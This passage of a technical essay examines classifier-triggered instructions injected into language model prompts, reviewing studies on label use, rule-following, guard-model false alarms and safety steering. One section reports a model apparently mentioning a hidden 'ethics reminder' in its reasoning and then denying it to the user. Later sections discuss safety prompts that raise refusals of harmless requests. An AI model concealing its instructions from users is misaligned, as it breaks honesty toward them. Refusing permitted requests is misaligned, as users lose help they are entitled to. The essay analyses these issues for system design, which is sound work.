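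Forethought proposes that companies pledge not to use undisclosed conditional interventions that degrade or alter answers, and that they publish "system specs" covering the whole deployed system. It concedes that such pledges offer rather weak protection until third parties can verify them, but they would still give employees a clear standard to hold the company to.

### What users can see

An operator can disclose that conditional instructions exist, publish their wording, or notify a user when one applies to her conversation. Anthropic's fallback notice does the last of these. The published prompts disclose the names of the six reminders and the purpose of one. Whether that would satisfy Forethought's pledge is debatable, since a user who knows that an "ip_reminder" exists can't tell what instructions it contains or whether her question triggered it.

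The published prompts are also incomplete. In September 2026, Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations, which its published prompt no longer mentioned (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*). The model described detailed rules for the tool and attributed them to unpublished blocks of text that vary with the features switched on. A model's account of its own input is weak evidence, but these rules were specific and didn't come from the published prompt, so an unpublished block is a likely source.

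Users seem to want more than this. Neumann and colleagues analysed collections of real system prompts and then surveyed 109 people about them. Participants overwhelmingly wanted transparency. They also wanted meaningful control, though what counted as meaningful depended on which part of the system's behaviour was at issue. The survey was small and concerned system prompts in general, so it gives only indirect evidence of what users would think about rules that switch on and off with their messages. According to the paper, users may also mistake the effects of a system prompt for traits of the model. Rules that switch on and off seem likely to worsen this problem, because a user who sees the assistant become guarded after one question has even less reason to suspect a change in its instructions.

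### A reminder that Claude mentioned and then denied

Asking a model whether a classifier has added instructions to its prompt is not a reliable way to find out. In 2026 an outside observer described sending Claude Opus 4.7 a harmless greeting in an unusual form, hoping to set off an automatic check. The model's visible reasoning mentioned that an "ethics reminder" seemed to have triggered, but when the observer asked about it, Claude said there was no such thing. The same happened in a second conversation. Later the reasoning appeared to include part of the reminder, including an instruction not to make users aware of it. The chat ended when the observer pointed this out, and further tests led to a switch from Opus 4.7 to an older model.

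Claude may have received a reminder and concealed it as instructed. Alternatively, the software may have attached the reminder to a single message and then removed it, so Claude's later input contained no reminder and the denial was an honest mistake. Claude may also have made the reminder up, a possibility the observer also took seriously.

Claude's unprompted mention of the reminder is weak evidence that Anthropic sent anything, though the observer thought it telling. The published Opus 4.7 prompt includes "ethics_reminder" in a list of six names, so in Anthropic's apps the model has the term in its input from the start, whether or not a classifier fires. The list is also evidence against the denial, because a flat statement that no ethics reminder exists contradicts the published prompt under any of the three readings.

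All the evidence comes from a few conversations on one account. The observer tried to run a comparison with an invented reminder name, but the switch to the older model prevented it. Above all, the observer never saw the input Claude received, and only a record of that input could settle the matter. An operator who wants users to know about an injected rule should have ordinary code display a notice, as Anthropic does for its fallback, rather than rely on the language model to mention it.

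### When the system prompt sets off a filter

When operators build on another company's model, their prompts must also pass that company's classifiers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they sometimes block innocent requests. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* warns that overly long or complex system prompts with intricate conditional logic can resemble attempts to disguise a prompt's purpose. Encoded data and hexadecimal sequences can also trigger the filters. A user might ask a harmless question and get an error message because of text the operator wrote.

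Keeping every rule in the system prompt permanently and sending only a label with each message produces the long conditional text that Anthropic warns about. If code instead evaluates the conditions and inserts a finished instruction, the prompt stays short and plain. The operator should also leave out metadata that the model doesn't need, such as a long hexadecimal identifier for the classifier's version.

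Anthropic gives no figures on how often this happens, and filters on newer models may behave differently. Length and conditional rules can't always cause the problem, since Anthropic's own Opus 5 prompt runs to thousands of words and is full of such rules, though the company may have tuned its filters with such text in mind. The problem is hard to find because a dynamic system prompt has many versions. Ten rules that switch on and off independently give 1,024 possible prompts, and a test with all ten switched off covers only one of them. The operator can at least send harmless messages with the most common combinations and record which rules were active whenever the provider's filter returns an error.

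## How models read labels, probabilities and conditional rules

A note such as "medication_dose, 0.82" helps only if the language model makes sensible use of it. One of the earlier attempts to measure this came from Xu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Small Models are Valuable Plug-ins for Large Language Models*. Their method, SuperICL, writes the label and confidence of a small classifier into the prompt of GPT-3.5, which then gives the final answer. The answer is itself a label, so it is easy to count how often the note helped. The method has four steps:

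1. Train RoBERTa, a small language model, as a classifier on all the labelled data for the task.
2. Draw some examples from that data (32 in the main tests) and run the classifier on each.
3. Write each example into the prompt as (*x*, *y*′, *c*, *y*): the text, the classifier's label, its confidence and the correct label.
4. Add the new text with the classifier's label and confidence, and let GPT-3.5 supply the missing correct label.

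On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, GPT-3.5 averaged 81.32 with ordinary examples, RoBERTa averaged 88.68, and the two combined averaged 89.90. Adding GPT-3.5 improved on RoBERTa's score by only 1.22 points, so most of the combined performance came from RoBERTa.

One of the tests, MRPC, involves deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. RoBERTa labeled one pair equivalent with a confidence of 0.82, the same as for the painkiller question. GPT-3.5 correctly overrode this label because the sentences named different men as the witness.

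### What the number added

Xu and colleagues then removed parts of the prompt to see which ones mattered. On MRPC, where RoBERTa alone scored 83.09, the accuracies were:

| | With confidence | Without confidence |
|---|---|---|
| With examples | 86.03 | 83.09 |
| Without examples | 83.59 | 83.58 |

When the prompt included examples, removing the confidence scores eliminated the whole gain over RoBERTa. Without the examples, the scores made a difference of 0.01 points, which is less than one sentence pair in a test set of 408 and presumably due to rounding. The scores helped only when the examples showed what they meant. A system prompt that contains a bare "0.82" is comparable to the condition with scores but no examples.

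The top left figure depends somewhat on which examples were in the prompt. Five random draws of examples gave results between 84.31 and 87.99, all above RoBERTa's. On MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the pattern was the same but much weaker. The scores added 0.56 points with examples and 0.05 without.

GPT-3.5 rarely overrode a good classifier. It changed 0.22 per cent of RoBERTa's labels on MNLI and 12.5 per cent on MRPC, mostly where RoBERTa's confidence was low. About 65 per cent of the MRPC changes were right. The rest replaced a correct label with a wrong one, since MRPC has only two labels.

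Relying on the classifier lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy when the classifier was usually wrong. ANLI is a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to make classifiers go wrong, and RoBERTa labelled only 30.78 per cent of them correctly, slightly worse than guessing among three labels. GPT-3.5 scored 54.69 per cent alone and 47.44 per cent with RoBERTa's labels in its prompt. The examples in that prompt came from MNLI, where RoBERTa was reliable, so they probably led GPT-3.5 to rely on its labels. An operator who puts examples in her prompt has the same problem if her users' messages change and she doesn't update the examples.

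### Stated probabilities and thresholds in current models

Newer models are much better than GPT-3.5 at weighing evidence about an unreliable source. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) gave seven models 324 scenarios in which they had to decide whether to rely on an imperfect partner, check its work, help it or take over. The scenarios stated all the rules and costs, so each of the three stages had a calculable best choice. GPT-5.6 Sol chose optimally at all three stages in 96.9 per cent of scenarios, Claude Sonnet 5 in 62.3 per cent and Qwen3.8 27B in 56.5 per cent.

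The weaker models usually changed their behaviour in the right direction but often by the wrong amount. In one scenario, the best choice was to keep a basic contract after the partner succeeded and switch to a performance contract after it failed. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after a success and an even more protective one after a failure. Sonnet 5 also paid for a test of the partner in 29 of the 32 scenarios where testing wasn't worth the price. A health assistant with this tendency would correctly respond differently to probabilities of 0.25 and 0.82 but would be too cautious at both.

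In 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities, which they would otherwise have had to work out. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six errors but got three decisions wrong that it had got right before. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of its eight errors but made five new ones. Each model had a net gain of one correct decision. These numbers are small, and planning over three stages is harder than applying one medication rule, but the models were given exact probabilities, which a classifier seldom provides.

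Comparing a number with a fixed limit is much simpler. *Test, then Route* (2026) examines how models carry out rules of the form "if P, then A, otherwise B", including one that flags an order if its total exceeds a limit. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, got 96.4 per cent of 168 selected cases right. It made one error in 28 on a comparison that code gets right every time, although this is a good result for a model of its size and larger ones may do better.

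The name of a label can matter more than its definition. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) tested models that choose from a list of labelled options and return a confidence score. When a label's name and its written definition disagreed, one model's accuracy fell to 13.6 per cent. That model gave a correct answer a higher confidence score than a wrong one about 81 per cent of the time with ordinary labels, but only about 24 per cent of the time with the misleading labels. Another model made the same decisions with both sets of labels.

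These are specialised decision models, and a chat model may behave differently. But if "medication_dose" has grown to cover vitamins, alcohol and missed tablets, an operator can easily avoid the risk by renaming the category instead of relying on a definition further up the prompt.

### Deference to a wrong label

Whether a model catches a wrong note seems to depend on what the note claims. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked models to find security flaws in C and C++ functions and gave them notes from a code analysis program. Some notes were true, some were false assurances that a missing safety check was present, and some were false alarms claiming that an existing check was missing. A model could detect either error by reading the function.

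False assurances made the model deepseek-chat miss more vulnerable functions. It recognised 75 per cent of them with true notes and 64 per cent with false assurances about the same operations. With false alarms, its accuracy rose from 67 to 79 per cent on functions whose flaw had been repaired, apparently because the alarm led it to look for the check, which it then found. The assurances did not mislead two of the four models in this first round, but those two called most functions vulnerable regardless of the notes. In a second round with seven new models, false assurances again shifted verdicts more than false alarms did, by 16 percentage points on average.

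For an operator, "harmless" and "not a dose question" are assurances, so it seems wise to write a note only when a category is active, as the earlier pseudocode does. But if the operator tells the model in the system prompt that every dose question will carry a label, a missing label becomes an assurance too. The prompt should include a warning that the classifier can miss dose questions.

False alarms may do more harm in a chat than in Liu and Gao's tests, because a function's code contains the evidence that refutes the alarm and a user's message often doesn't. A model can tell from a message that a question is about fertiliser, but not whether someone asking about a large dose is a nurse. Liu and Gao also describe an experiment by Shahriar and colleagues, who told models that an automated analysis had marked a piece of code as safe or vulnerable. The label influenced all eight models, mostly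 by changing how readily they flagged code, with less effect on how well they told vulnerable code from safe code.

Telling the model to be sceptical didn't work reliably. Liu and Gao's best instruction, which presented the assurances as claims to verify, raised accuracy under false assurances by 18 points on the first set of functions, but the gain did not hold up on new ones. A separate call to the model, which checked each note against the code and forwarded the ones it refuted, recovered 12 points of accuracy on 300 unseen pairs of functions without reducing accuracy when the notes were true. For a second model the gain was half as large and not statistically significant. True notes had improved accuracy by only about two points, so an operator should also check that her metadata helps at all.

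### Compliance as rules pile up

Everything so far concerns one note at a time, but a real system prompt may contain dozens of rules. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, an unreviewed preprint, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules that a program could check. Five rules covered things like length and the closing sentence, and the rest required or banned particular words. The table shows the percentage of essays that met every rule.

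| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94 | 75 | 24 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92 | 83 | 31 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85 | 59 | 12 | 0 |
| Qwen 35B | 73 | 45 | 10 | 0 |
| Qwen 27B | 59 | 35 | 9 | 1 |

The collapse looks worse than it is, because an essay fails if it breaks a single rule. If a model follows each rule with probability *q* and the failures are independent, it follows all *n* rules with probability *qⁿ*. Sonnet 5's 24 per cent at 40 rules corresponds to a *q* of about 0.965, and its 94 per cent at 10 rules to about 0.994, so reliability per rule fell by only about three points. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) likewise found that success on individual instructions held up much better than success on all of them together. Which figure matters depends on the rules, since an assistant can acceptably miss one banned word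 in forty but not the rule about the pharmacist.

Compliance declines much more steeply when instructions interfere with each other. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) gave models up to twenty instructions drawn at random from a list covering format, length, wording and content. The share of instructions followed was about 96 per cent with one instruction, but with twenty it fell to 60 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20 per cent for GPT-5-mini. In one response to a prompt with eight instructions, GPT-5-mini followed an instruction to use JSON, a strict data format, which broke four others, including one that required a heading. Of the 231 pairs of instructions, 15 were logically impossible to satisfy together, and roughly a tenth of the rest failed together more often than their separate failure rates would predict. *Boosting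 Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) also identifies tension between instructions as an important cause of the decline.

An operator can't tell much about how her prompt will perform from the number of rules alone, because models follow simple rules that don't interact more easily than demanding ones. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, gave GPT-4o mini rules that each replaced one word with another in a meaningless text. Although the model is small and dates from 2024, it could handle 37 or 38 rules before its accuracy dropped below 95 per cent. *ComplexIF* (2026) tested 14 models on demanding constraints over several turns. Most models' pass rate with three constraints was about a third of their pass rate with one, so each additional constraint cut the rate by roughly 40 per cent.

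In all these tests, most or all of the rules applied at once. The health assistant's permanent rules would mostly be inactive, because a question about an appointment, for example, triggers neither the dose rule nor the symptom rule. There is less evidence on how models handle inactive rules. Kutomanov's review of the field describes AgentIF, a test built from the instructions of real applications, many of them long and some conditional. The best model fully satisfied fewer than 30 per cent of them. This doesn't show how much the conditions contributed to the failures, but a model can fail on a conditional rule by misjudging whether it applies. A model that judged each of 50 conditions correctly 99 per cent of the time, independently, would get all 50 right for only 61 per cent of messages (0.99⁵⁰).

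Compliance also depends on where in the answer a rule applies. The same review describes an experiment by Mittal in which models had to follow formatting rules while solving another task. Compliance with bans hardly fell, while compliance with rules about the end of the answer fell most, by up to 50 per cent. Repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to between 90 and 100 per cent. A referral to a pharmacist usually comes at the end of an answer, so these results favour putting a reminder beside the newest message.

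Anand and Chattaraj also tried having a language model rewrite the list of instructions once, grouping related ones and stating which take precedence in a conflict. This raised GPT-5-mini's compliance by 11 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 3, and barely changed Sonnet 4.6's. A dynamic system prompt has too many versions to rewrite them all, but the operator could rewrite the most common ones in advance.

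### The same description in two places

Some classifiers label the user instead of the message, for instance as a child, a nurse or a pregnant woman. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when such a label moves from the user's message to the system prompt. They told six models from 2024 that the user belonged to one of 50 demographic groups, and asked for a 200-word description of each group in turn. A sentiment classifier then scored how negative each description was.

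Let *s*(*i*, *j*) be the negative sentiment when the model describes group *j* to a user from group *i*. For each described group, the researchers took the gap between the most and the least negative version,

*B*(*j*) = maxᵢ *s*(*i*, *j*) − minᵢ *s*(*i*, *j*),

and averaged it over all groups. A large average means that the descriptions depend heavily on who is supposedly asking. The average was higher with the system prompt for five of the six models. The difference was 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.127 for GPT-4o, while GPT-4o mini showed practically none (−0.003). When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as people who help to preserve inequality. When the user said so herself, it gave a neutral account of their views and backgrounds.

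The researchers also had the models rank four cases by priority in 40 scenarios, and the position of the description again changed some results. In one scenario about organ transplants, Gemini 1.5 Pro imitated Black vernacular when the system prompt described the user as Black. It also swapped the second and third patients compared with its ranking when the user gave the same information.

However, the user's message only stated the identity, while the system prompt also told the model to answer in a way that stayed true to it. That extra instruction could well explain much of the difference, including the imitated dialect. The experiment shows that a description of the user plus a vague instruction to adapt to it can badly distort answers, but it doesn't show how much placing them in the system prompt contributes by itself.

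Eliav's test isolates position better, but it used formatting rules, not descriptions of people. It placed identical rules in the system prompt or at the start of the user's message. With 160 rules, the user's message worked better for Claude Haiku 4.5, by 6.6 points, and for Qwen 35B, by 5.1. The system prompt worked better for Gemini 3.5 Flash, by 8.7 points, and for Qwen 27B, by 1.8. Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference. An operator therefore can't assume that a model will follow uncontested rules better in the system prompt just because the system prompt has more authority. She has to test both positions on her own model, and again when she changes models.

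### What to settle in code

Code should compare the score with the threshold. It should also choose which rules go into the prompt, at least when there are more than a handful, because the model can't misapply an omitted rule or treat it as conflicting with another.

Code should also resolve conflicts between rules. Suppose the symptom rule asks for an answer of at most 50 words, and the dose rule asks for the leaflet's figure, its warnings and a referral. If a message triggers both, the model has no instruction about which rule takes priority. Ten rules make 45 pairs, so a person can review them all in an afternoon and record which rule has priority in each conflict. The software can then drop or shorten the other rule before sending the prompt to the model.

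Replacing a label about the user with a specific instruction is safer. Instead of inserting "the user is pregnant" and asking the model to take this into account, code can insert "If a medicine comes up, include the leaflet's advice on pregnancy." The model is then less likely to change its tone or its assumptions about the user in answers that have nothing to do with medicines.

The language model should still judge whether the rule fits the message, and the conditional wording described earlier lets it do so without a score. An operator who also wants the model to weigh the score should follow SuperICL and include a few past messages with their scores and correct labels. Two or four examples were enough on the easier tasks Xu and colleagues tried. The operator should take the examples from recent traffic and keep the score only if it improves the answers.

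## How far injected advice changes responses

Most of the tests described so far had answers that a program could check. A health assistant writes free text, so testing whether a note improves its answers requires comparing whole responses written with and without it. Huang and colleagues made this comparison for GPT-4o-mini, using advice from GuardAdvisor, the guard model they trained for their soft-gating design.

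In that design, the software adds GuardAdvisor's label and explanation to the query, and the language model answers the enlarged prompt. In the test, GPT-4o-mini answered each query with and without the explanation, and another language model judged which response was better. All the queries were harmless. Some, the robustness queries, contained noise such as typing errors or s p a c e d - o u t letters. The others, the honesty queries, asked for things that a language model can't do or doesn't know, such as a live weather forecast.

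Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini write the advice. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the judge preferred each response. The rest were ties.

| Source of the advice | Robustness: with advice | Robustness: without | Honesty: with advice | Honesty: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardAdvisor | 63.11 | 34.29 | 68.79 | 28.03 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.11 | 52.16 | 64.02 | 33.60 |
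| GPT-4o | 39.48 | 59.08 | 54.47 | 44.14 |

GPT-4o's advice made responses to noisy queries worse, although GPT-4o was slightly better than GuardAdvisor at telling harmful queries from harmless ones (91.4 against 90.5 per cent average accuracy). An operator therefore can't infer from a classifier's accuracy that its explanations will help. If the sample was 347 robustness queries, which fits the win and loss percentages, responses written with GPT-4o's advice won 137 comparisons and lost 205, a difference very unlikely to be chance. With GPT-4o-mini's advice to itself, responses won 160 and lost 181, which could easily be chance.

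### What the judge rewarded

One training example may explain why GuardAdvisor did better on noisy queries. Its explanation points out the spaced-out letters and then restates the question in clean text. If GuardAdvisor often does this, the language model receives a readable copy of the question, so some of the gain comes from the repaired text rather than the warning, and a spelling corrector might achieve much the same effect.

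On the honesty queries, the judge's instructions rank an honest acknowledgement of limitations first, guidance for the user second and a solution third. The injected advice describes those same limitations. A high win rate is therefore good evidence that GPT-4o-mini took the advice into account, but weaker evidence that users would like the result. Someone who wants to know what to pack for Paris may prefer the typical temperatures for April to a thorough explanation of why the model can't see the forecast.

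GPT-4o-mini also won 64 to 34 on honesty when it wrote its own advice, compared with no advice. The advice added no outside knowledge, so much of the gain seems to come from examining the query for problems before answering it. A permanent sentence in the system prompt asking the model to admit what it can't do might achieve part of this gain without a classifier. Huang and colleagues compared advice only with no advice, so we don't know how much. They also don't name the judge model or report that humans checked its verdicts.

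The advice was next to the query in the user's message, so the win rates may not hold for a note in the system prompt. No user argued against the advice, either.

The earlier figure of about 2 to 10 per cent for added running time is probably too low for this design. Huang and colleagues measured 22 milliseconds for GuardAdvisor and 842 for Llama 3.1 8B's answer to a harmless query. They counted a second run of the language model only for harmful queries, but their design also reruns harmless queries that get an honesty or robustness note. If one query in ten gets such a note, those reruns add about another 10 per cent. An operator can avoid the second run by waiting for the classifier before starting the language model. This adds only the classifier's 22 milliseconds, or less than 3 per cent, plus the time to process a slightly longer prompt.

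### Advice on harmful queries

Huang and colleagues give two examples of sensitive queries: a request for an erotic story and a factual question about sexual intercourse. A hard gate refuses the factual question, while the language model answers it sensibly both with and without the advice. This example therefore shows a drawback of the hard gate but no benefit from the advice. Huang and colleagues conclude that their method reduces over-refusal, but they report no refusal rates.

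They do give a theoretical bound. Let *R* be the expected harm of a response, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let β be the probability that the model breaks the policy even though the advice told it to refuse. A hard gate always refuses a flagged query, so its expected harm there is zero. Advice can add at most β:

*R*(advice) ≤ *R*(hard gate) + β.

This is correct, but everything now depends on β, which they didn't measure. They argue that β is very small because a concrete explanation makes the first words of a refusal more likely. They also point out that software can make β zero by forcing the response to begin with a refusal, but that turns the design back into a hard gate.

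An operator can estimate β by sending *N* flagged messages through her system and counting the share of responses that break the policy, β̂. The paper's formula then gives, with 95 per cent confidence,

β ≤ β̂ + √(ln 40 / 2*N*).

With 500 messages and no failures, the limit is 6.1 per cent. The formula is loose when failures are rare, and an exact calculation for this case gives 0.6 per cent. Both figures apply only to messages like those in the sample. A user who keeps rewording a request until the model ignores the advice doesn't send a random sample of messages, so β may be much higher for her.

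### A hint in the middle of the response

A classifier can also watch the response while the model writes it. Anthropic's response steering adds instructions to the system prompt, but Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich (2025), in *SAFENUDGE*, insert a hint into the model's own turn. Their method works as follows:

1. As the model generates tokens, a classifier estimates the probability that the text so far is unsafe.
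2. If the probability exceeds a threshold (0.5 in the main tests), the software removes the latest token and inserts a fixed hint. The hint reads as if the model had caught itself about to write something unsafe and resolved to keep the response safe.
3. The software repeats the last few tokens from before the hint, so that the sentence continues smoothly, and the model carries on. The user doesn't see the hint.

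The software inserts at most one hint per response. Fonseca and colleagues tested two classifiers, a small network that reads the language model's internal vector for the latest token and WildGuard, which reads the text. They used Llama 3.1 8B and 260 harmful requests, each set up so that the model had already begun to comply. For comparison, they had the model review its finished response and replace it with a refusal if it seemed unsafe. WildGuard and Llama Guard each judged the responses. IFEval measures ordinary usefulness through tasks with instructions that a program can check. All figures are percentages.

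| | No safeguard | Hint, small network | Hint, WildGuard | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, according to WildGuard | 78.8 | 45.0 | 41.5 | 21.5 |
| Unsafe, according to Llama Guard | 55.4 | 25.0 | 27.3 | 13.1 |
| Success on IFEval | 60.8 | 55.0 | 55.8 | 48.5 |

Fonseca and colleagues report that steering reduced the rate of unsafe responses by 28.1 to 37.3 percentage points. Both figures are for the version that used WildGuard as the classifier, and for the 37.3-point figure WildGuard also judged the responses it had helped to steer. When Llama Guard was the judge, the small network achieved a slightly larger reduction than WildGuard, of 30.4 points. With either judge, a single fixed sentence prevented about half of the unsafe responses, and the review afterwards prevented about three quarters.

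The loss of 5.0 to 5.8 points on IFEval equals 13 to 15 of 260 tasks. WildGuard rarely triggered a hint on these tasks, so some of its loss is probably random variation between runs. Its effect on speed was clearer. It raised the time per token on ordinary tasks from 0.26 to 0.93 seconds because it had to keep checking until the response ended. The small network raised it only to 0.31 seconds, but that method needs the model's internal vectors, which an operator who rents a model through an API usually can't get.

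The same method had much less effect on an "uncensored" variant of Llama 3.1 8B, altered to remove refusals. Unsafe responses fell from 98.5 to 93.5 per cent with either classifier as measured by WildGuard, and from 82.7 to about 70 per cent as measured by Llama Guard. A plausible explanation is that the hint works by bringing back refusal habits from training, and the altered model has few of them left. Poor detection is unlikely to be the main reason, because WildGuard judges the text regardless of which model wrote it. An operator who fine-tunes her model for a friendlier tone could accidentally weaken its refusal habits, so she should test her injected rules again afterwards.

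### Caution and discrimination

If an injected rule raises refusals of unsafe requests from 84 to 93 per cent, the model may have become better at recognising such requests, or it may be refusing more requests of every kind. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) separates these effects using signal detection theory, a method from psychology for studying decisions under uncertainty.

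Let *H* be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and *F* the share of safe requests that it refuses. Discriminability, *d*′, measures how well its refusals separate the two kinds of request. The criterion, *c*, measures response bias, and a lower value means a greater readiness to refuse:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1, and 0.16 becomes about −1.

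Suppose a model refuses 84 of 100 unsafe requests and 16 of 100 safe ones. Then *d*′ = 1 − (−1) = 2 and *c* = 0. After the operator adds a safety prompt, the model refuses 93 unsafe requests and 31 safe ones. The positions are now about 1.5 and −0.5, so *d*′ is still 2 and *c* has dropped to −0.5. The model refuses more readily but is no better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones. If it had refused 93 unsafe requests and still only 16 safe ones, *d*′ would have risen to 2.5.

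Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote 72 system prompts covering eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests, asking for clarification and relying on evidence. For each priority, they wrote vague prompts, explicit prompts with stated conditions, and explicit prompts that also included instructions for doubtful cases. Ten open models answered the same 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under every prompt. Because of the cost, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got only 28 to 30 requests each.

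The prompts mainly changed the criterion. It averaged 0.553 with the prompts about answering and 0.302 with those about refusing, and it was lower with the refusal prompts in all 13 models. After accounting for differences between models and levels of detail, the choice of priority explained 29 per cent of the remaining variation in the criterion but only 8 per cent of that in discriminability, *d*′. Average *d*′ was highest with the prompts about answering, at 2.46, and lowest with those about evidence, at 2.25.

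More detailed wording didn't make the models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones either. The criterion fell from 0.506 with vague prompts to 0.435 with explicit ones and 0.363 with explicit ones that covered doubtful cases, while *d*′ was 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41, a difference that could be chance. An operator who writes a longer and more precise safety rule should therefore expect more refusals, including some of harmless requests. This matters less for the conditional medication rule suggested earlier, because telling a dose question from a question about appointments is presumably much easier than telling a harmful request from a harmless one.

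Discriminability varied far more between models than between priorities. On the same 850 requests, *d*′ was 1.79 for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.02 for Gemma 4 31B, a gap about six times as large as the one between the best and worst priorities.

The measurements have weaknesses. Llama 3.1 8B sorted the responses into six types without seeing the requests. A human who labelled 105 of them agreed with the final automated label on 72. Agreement was good for plain refusals (18 of 21) and very poor for responses that gave limited help and offered a safe alternative (5 of 27). The analysis counts that last type as not refusing, so a model's score can fall when it declines a dangerous request and suggests something better. For the three frontier models, the sample contained as few as eight unsafe requests, too few to say much about any one model. But the main result was the same when the researchers used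 only the ten open models and when they limited all 13 to the same 28 requests.

### What the classifier has to add

Gupta and Tanwisuth kept each system prompt fixed while the requests changed. Their averages allow a rough estimate of how much it could help to instead add the cautious prompt only when a classifier flags the message.

In this example, a permissive prompt has a criterion *c* of 0.553 and a cautious one has a criterion of 0.302. Both have a *d*′ of 2.37, about the average in the study. The function Φ, the inverse of *z*, turns a position back into a share, so the refusal rates are *H* = Φ(*d*′/2 − *c*) and *F* = Φ(−*d*′/2 − *c*). A hypothetical classifier flags 86 per cent of unsafe requests and 5 per cent of safe ones, roughly GuardAdvisor's rates on its own test data, and its mistakes are unrelated to the language model's.

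| | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive prompt for all | 73.6% | 4.1% | 2.37 |
| Cautious prompt for all | 81.1% | 6.9% | 2.37 |
| Cautious prompt for a random half | 77.4% | 5.5% | 2.35 |
| Cautious prompt for flagged requests | 80.1% | 4.2% | 2.57 |
| Permissive prompt, flagged requests blocked | 96.3% | 8.9% | 3.13 |

Adding the cautious prompt at random doesn't improve how well the system distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones. Adding it only to requests the classifier flags produces nearly all the extra refusals of unsafe requests and hardly any of the extra refusals of safe ones. The whole improvement comes from the classifier, because neither prompt makes the language model better at telling the requests apart.

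Even with a perfect classifier, the model would refuse only 81.1 per cent of unsafe requests, because that is its refusal rate with the cautious prompt. A firmer rule would raise that limit, but it would also make the model refuse more of the safe requests flagged by mistake, until the system behaved much like the hard gate in the last row. The calculation is also somewhat optimistic, since the language model probably often gets the same requests wrong as the classifier. The share of flags that are correct depends on how common unsafe requests are, which the table doesn't show.

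The health assistant's operator can use the same two measures for referrals instead of refusals. *H* is then the share of dose questions that get a referral to the pharmacist, and *F* is the share of other messages that get a needless one. Suppose that without a rule the assistant refers 50 per cent of dose questions and 5 per cent of other messages, which gives a *d*′ of 1.64. A permanent rule raises these shares to 90 and 30 per cent, but raises *d*′ only to 1.81. If the triggered rule gives 85 and 7 per cent, *d*′ is 2.51, and the classifier is worth having. If the permanent rule had given 90 and 6 per cent, the operator could use it without the classifier.

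An explanation such as GuardAdvisor's might do more than any of these prompts, because it describes what is wrong with the specific message. To test this, the operator can pair some flagged test messages with explanations written for other flagged messages. If the responses are as good as with the correct explanations, the model is reacting to the presence of a warning, not its content. The operator can then replace the explanation with a fixed instruction, which is cheaper and can't carry the user's words into the system prompt.

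## How classifier errors reach the response

The share of warnings that are correct depends on how common harmful messages are, as well as on the classifier's accuracy. Harmful messages are rare in most products, so even with a classifier as accurate as GuardAdvisor, most of the warnings in an operator's prompts may be wrong.

Huang and colleagues put GuardAdvisor's accuracy at 95.08 per cent on harmless messages and 85.95 per cent on harmful ones. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 messages are harmful. GuardAdvisor flags about 86 of them (100 × 0.8595), but also about 487 of the 9,900 harmless messages (9,900 × 0.0492). Only 15 per cent of its 573 warnings are correct. If π is the share of messages that are harmful, *H* the share of harmful messages that the classifier flags and *F* the share of harmless messages that it flags, the general formula is

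share of warnings that are correct = π*H* / [π*H* + (1 − π)*F*].

A guard model that catches more harmful messages can do much worse on this measure. The table applies accuracies from the same paper to the same 10,000 messages.

| Guard model | Harmful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardAdvisor | 86 | 487 | 15% |
| WildGuard | 89 | 825 | 10% |
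| Llama Guard 4 | 94 | 3,529 | 3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 96 | 4,249 | 2% |

GuardAdvisor went through a similar stage. After the first part of its training, which taught it to imitate labelled examples, it correctly classified 97.78 per cent of harmful messages but only 68.99 per cent of harmless ones. In the example, the rest of the training removes almost 2,600 false alarms but also 12 correct warnings.

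These figures illustrate the arithmetic, and an operator's could differ. About 70 per cent of the harmless test messages come from two collections made for testing moderation, so they are probably harder than ordinary traffic. If GuardAdvisor's false alarm rate on ordinary messages were a tenth as high, 64 per cent of its warnings would be correct. Huang and colleagues also counted a prediction as correct only if the explanation fitted the label, so GuardAdvisor may have given some of the 487 messages the right label.

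The choice of test set can even reverse a ranking. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, drew short texts from 17 benchmarks for guard models. Llama Guard 3 recognised 92 per cent of the safe texts and raised fewer false alarms than WildGuard. If Llama Guard 3 had the same rates in the example, 8 per cent of its warnings would be correct.

Topic labels are more likely to be correct because the topics are less rare. If one message in ten is a dose question and the health assistant's classifier has GuardAdvisor's error rates, 66 per cent of the messages that trigger the medication rule are dose questions.

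### What a false alarm does to the answer

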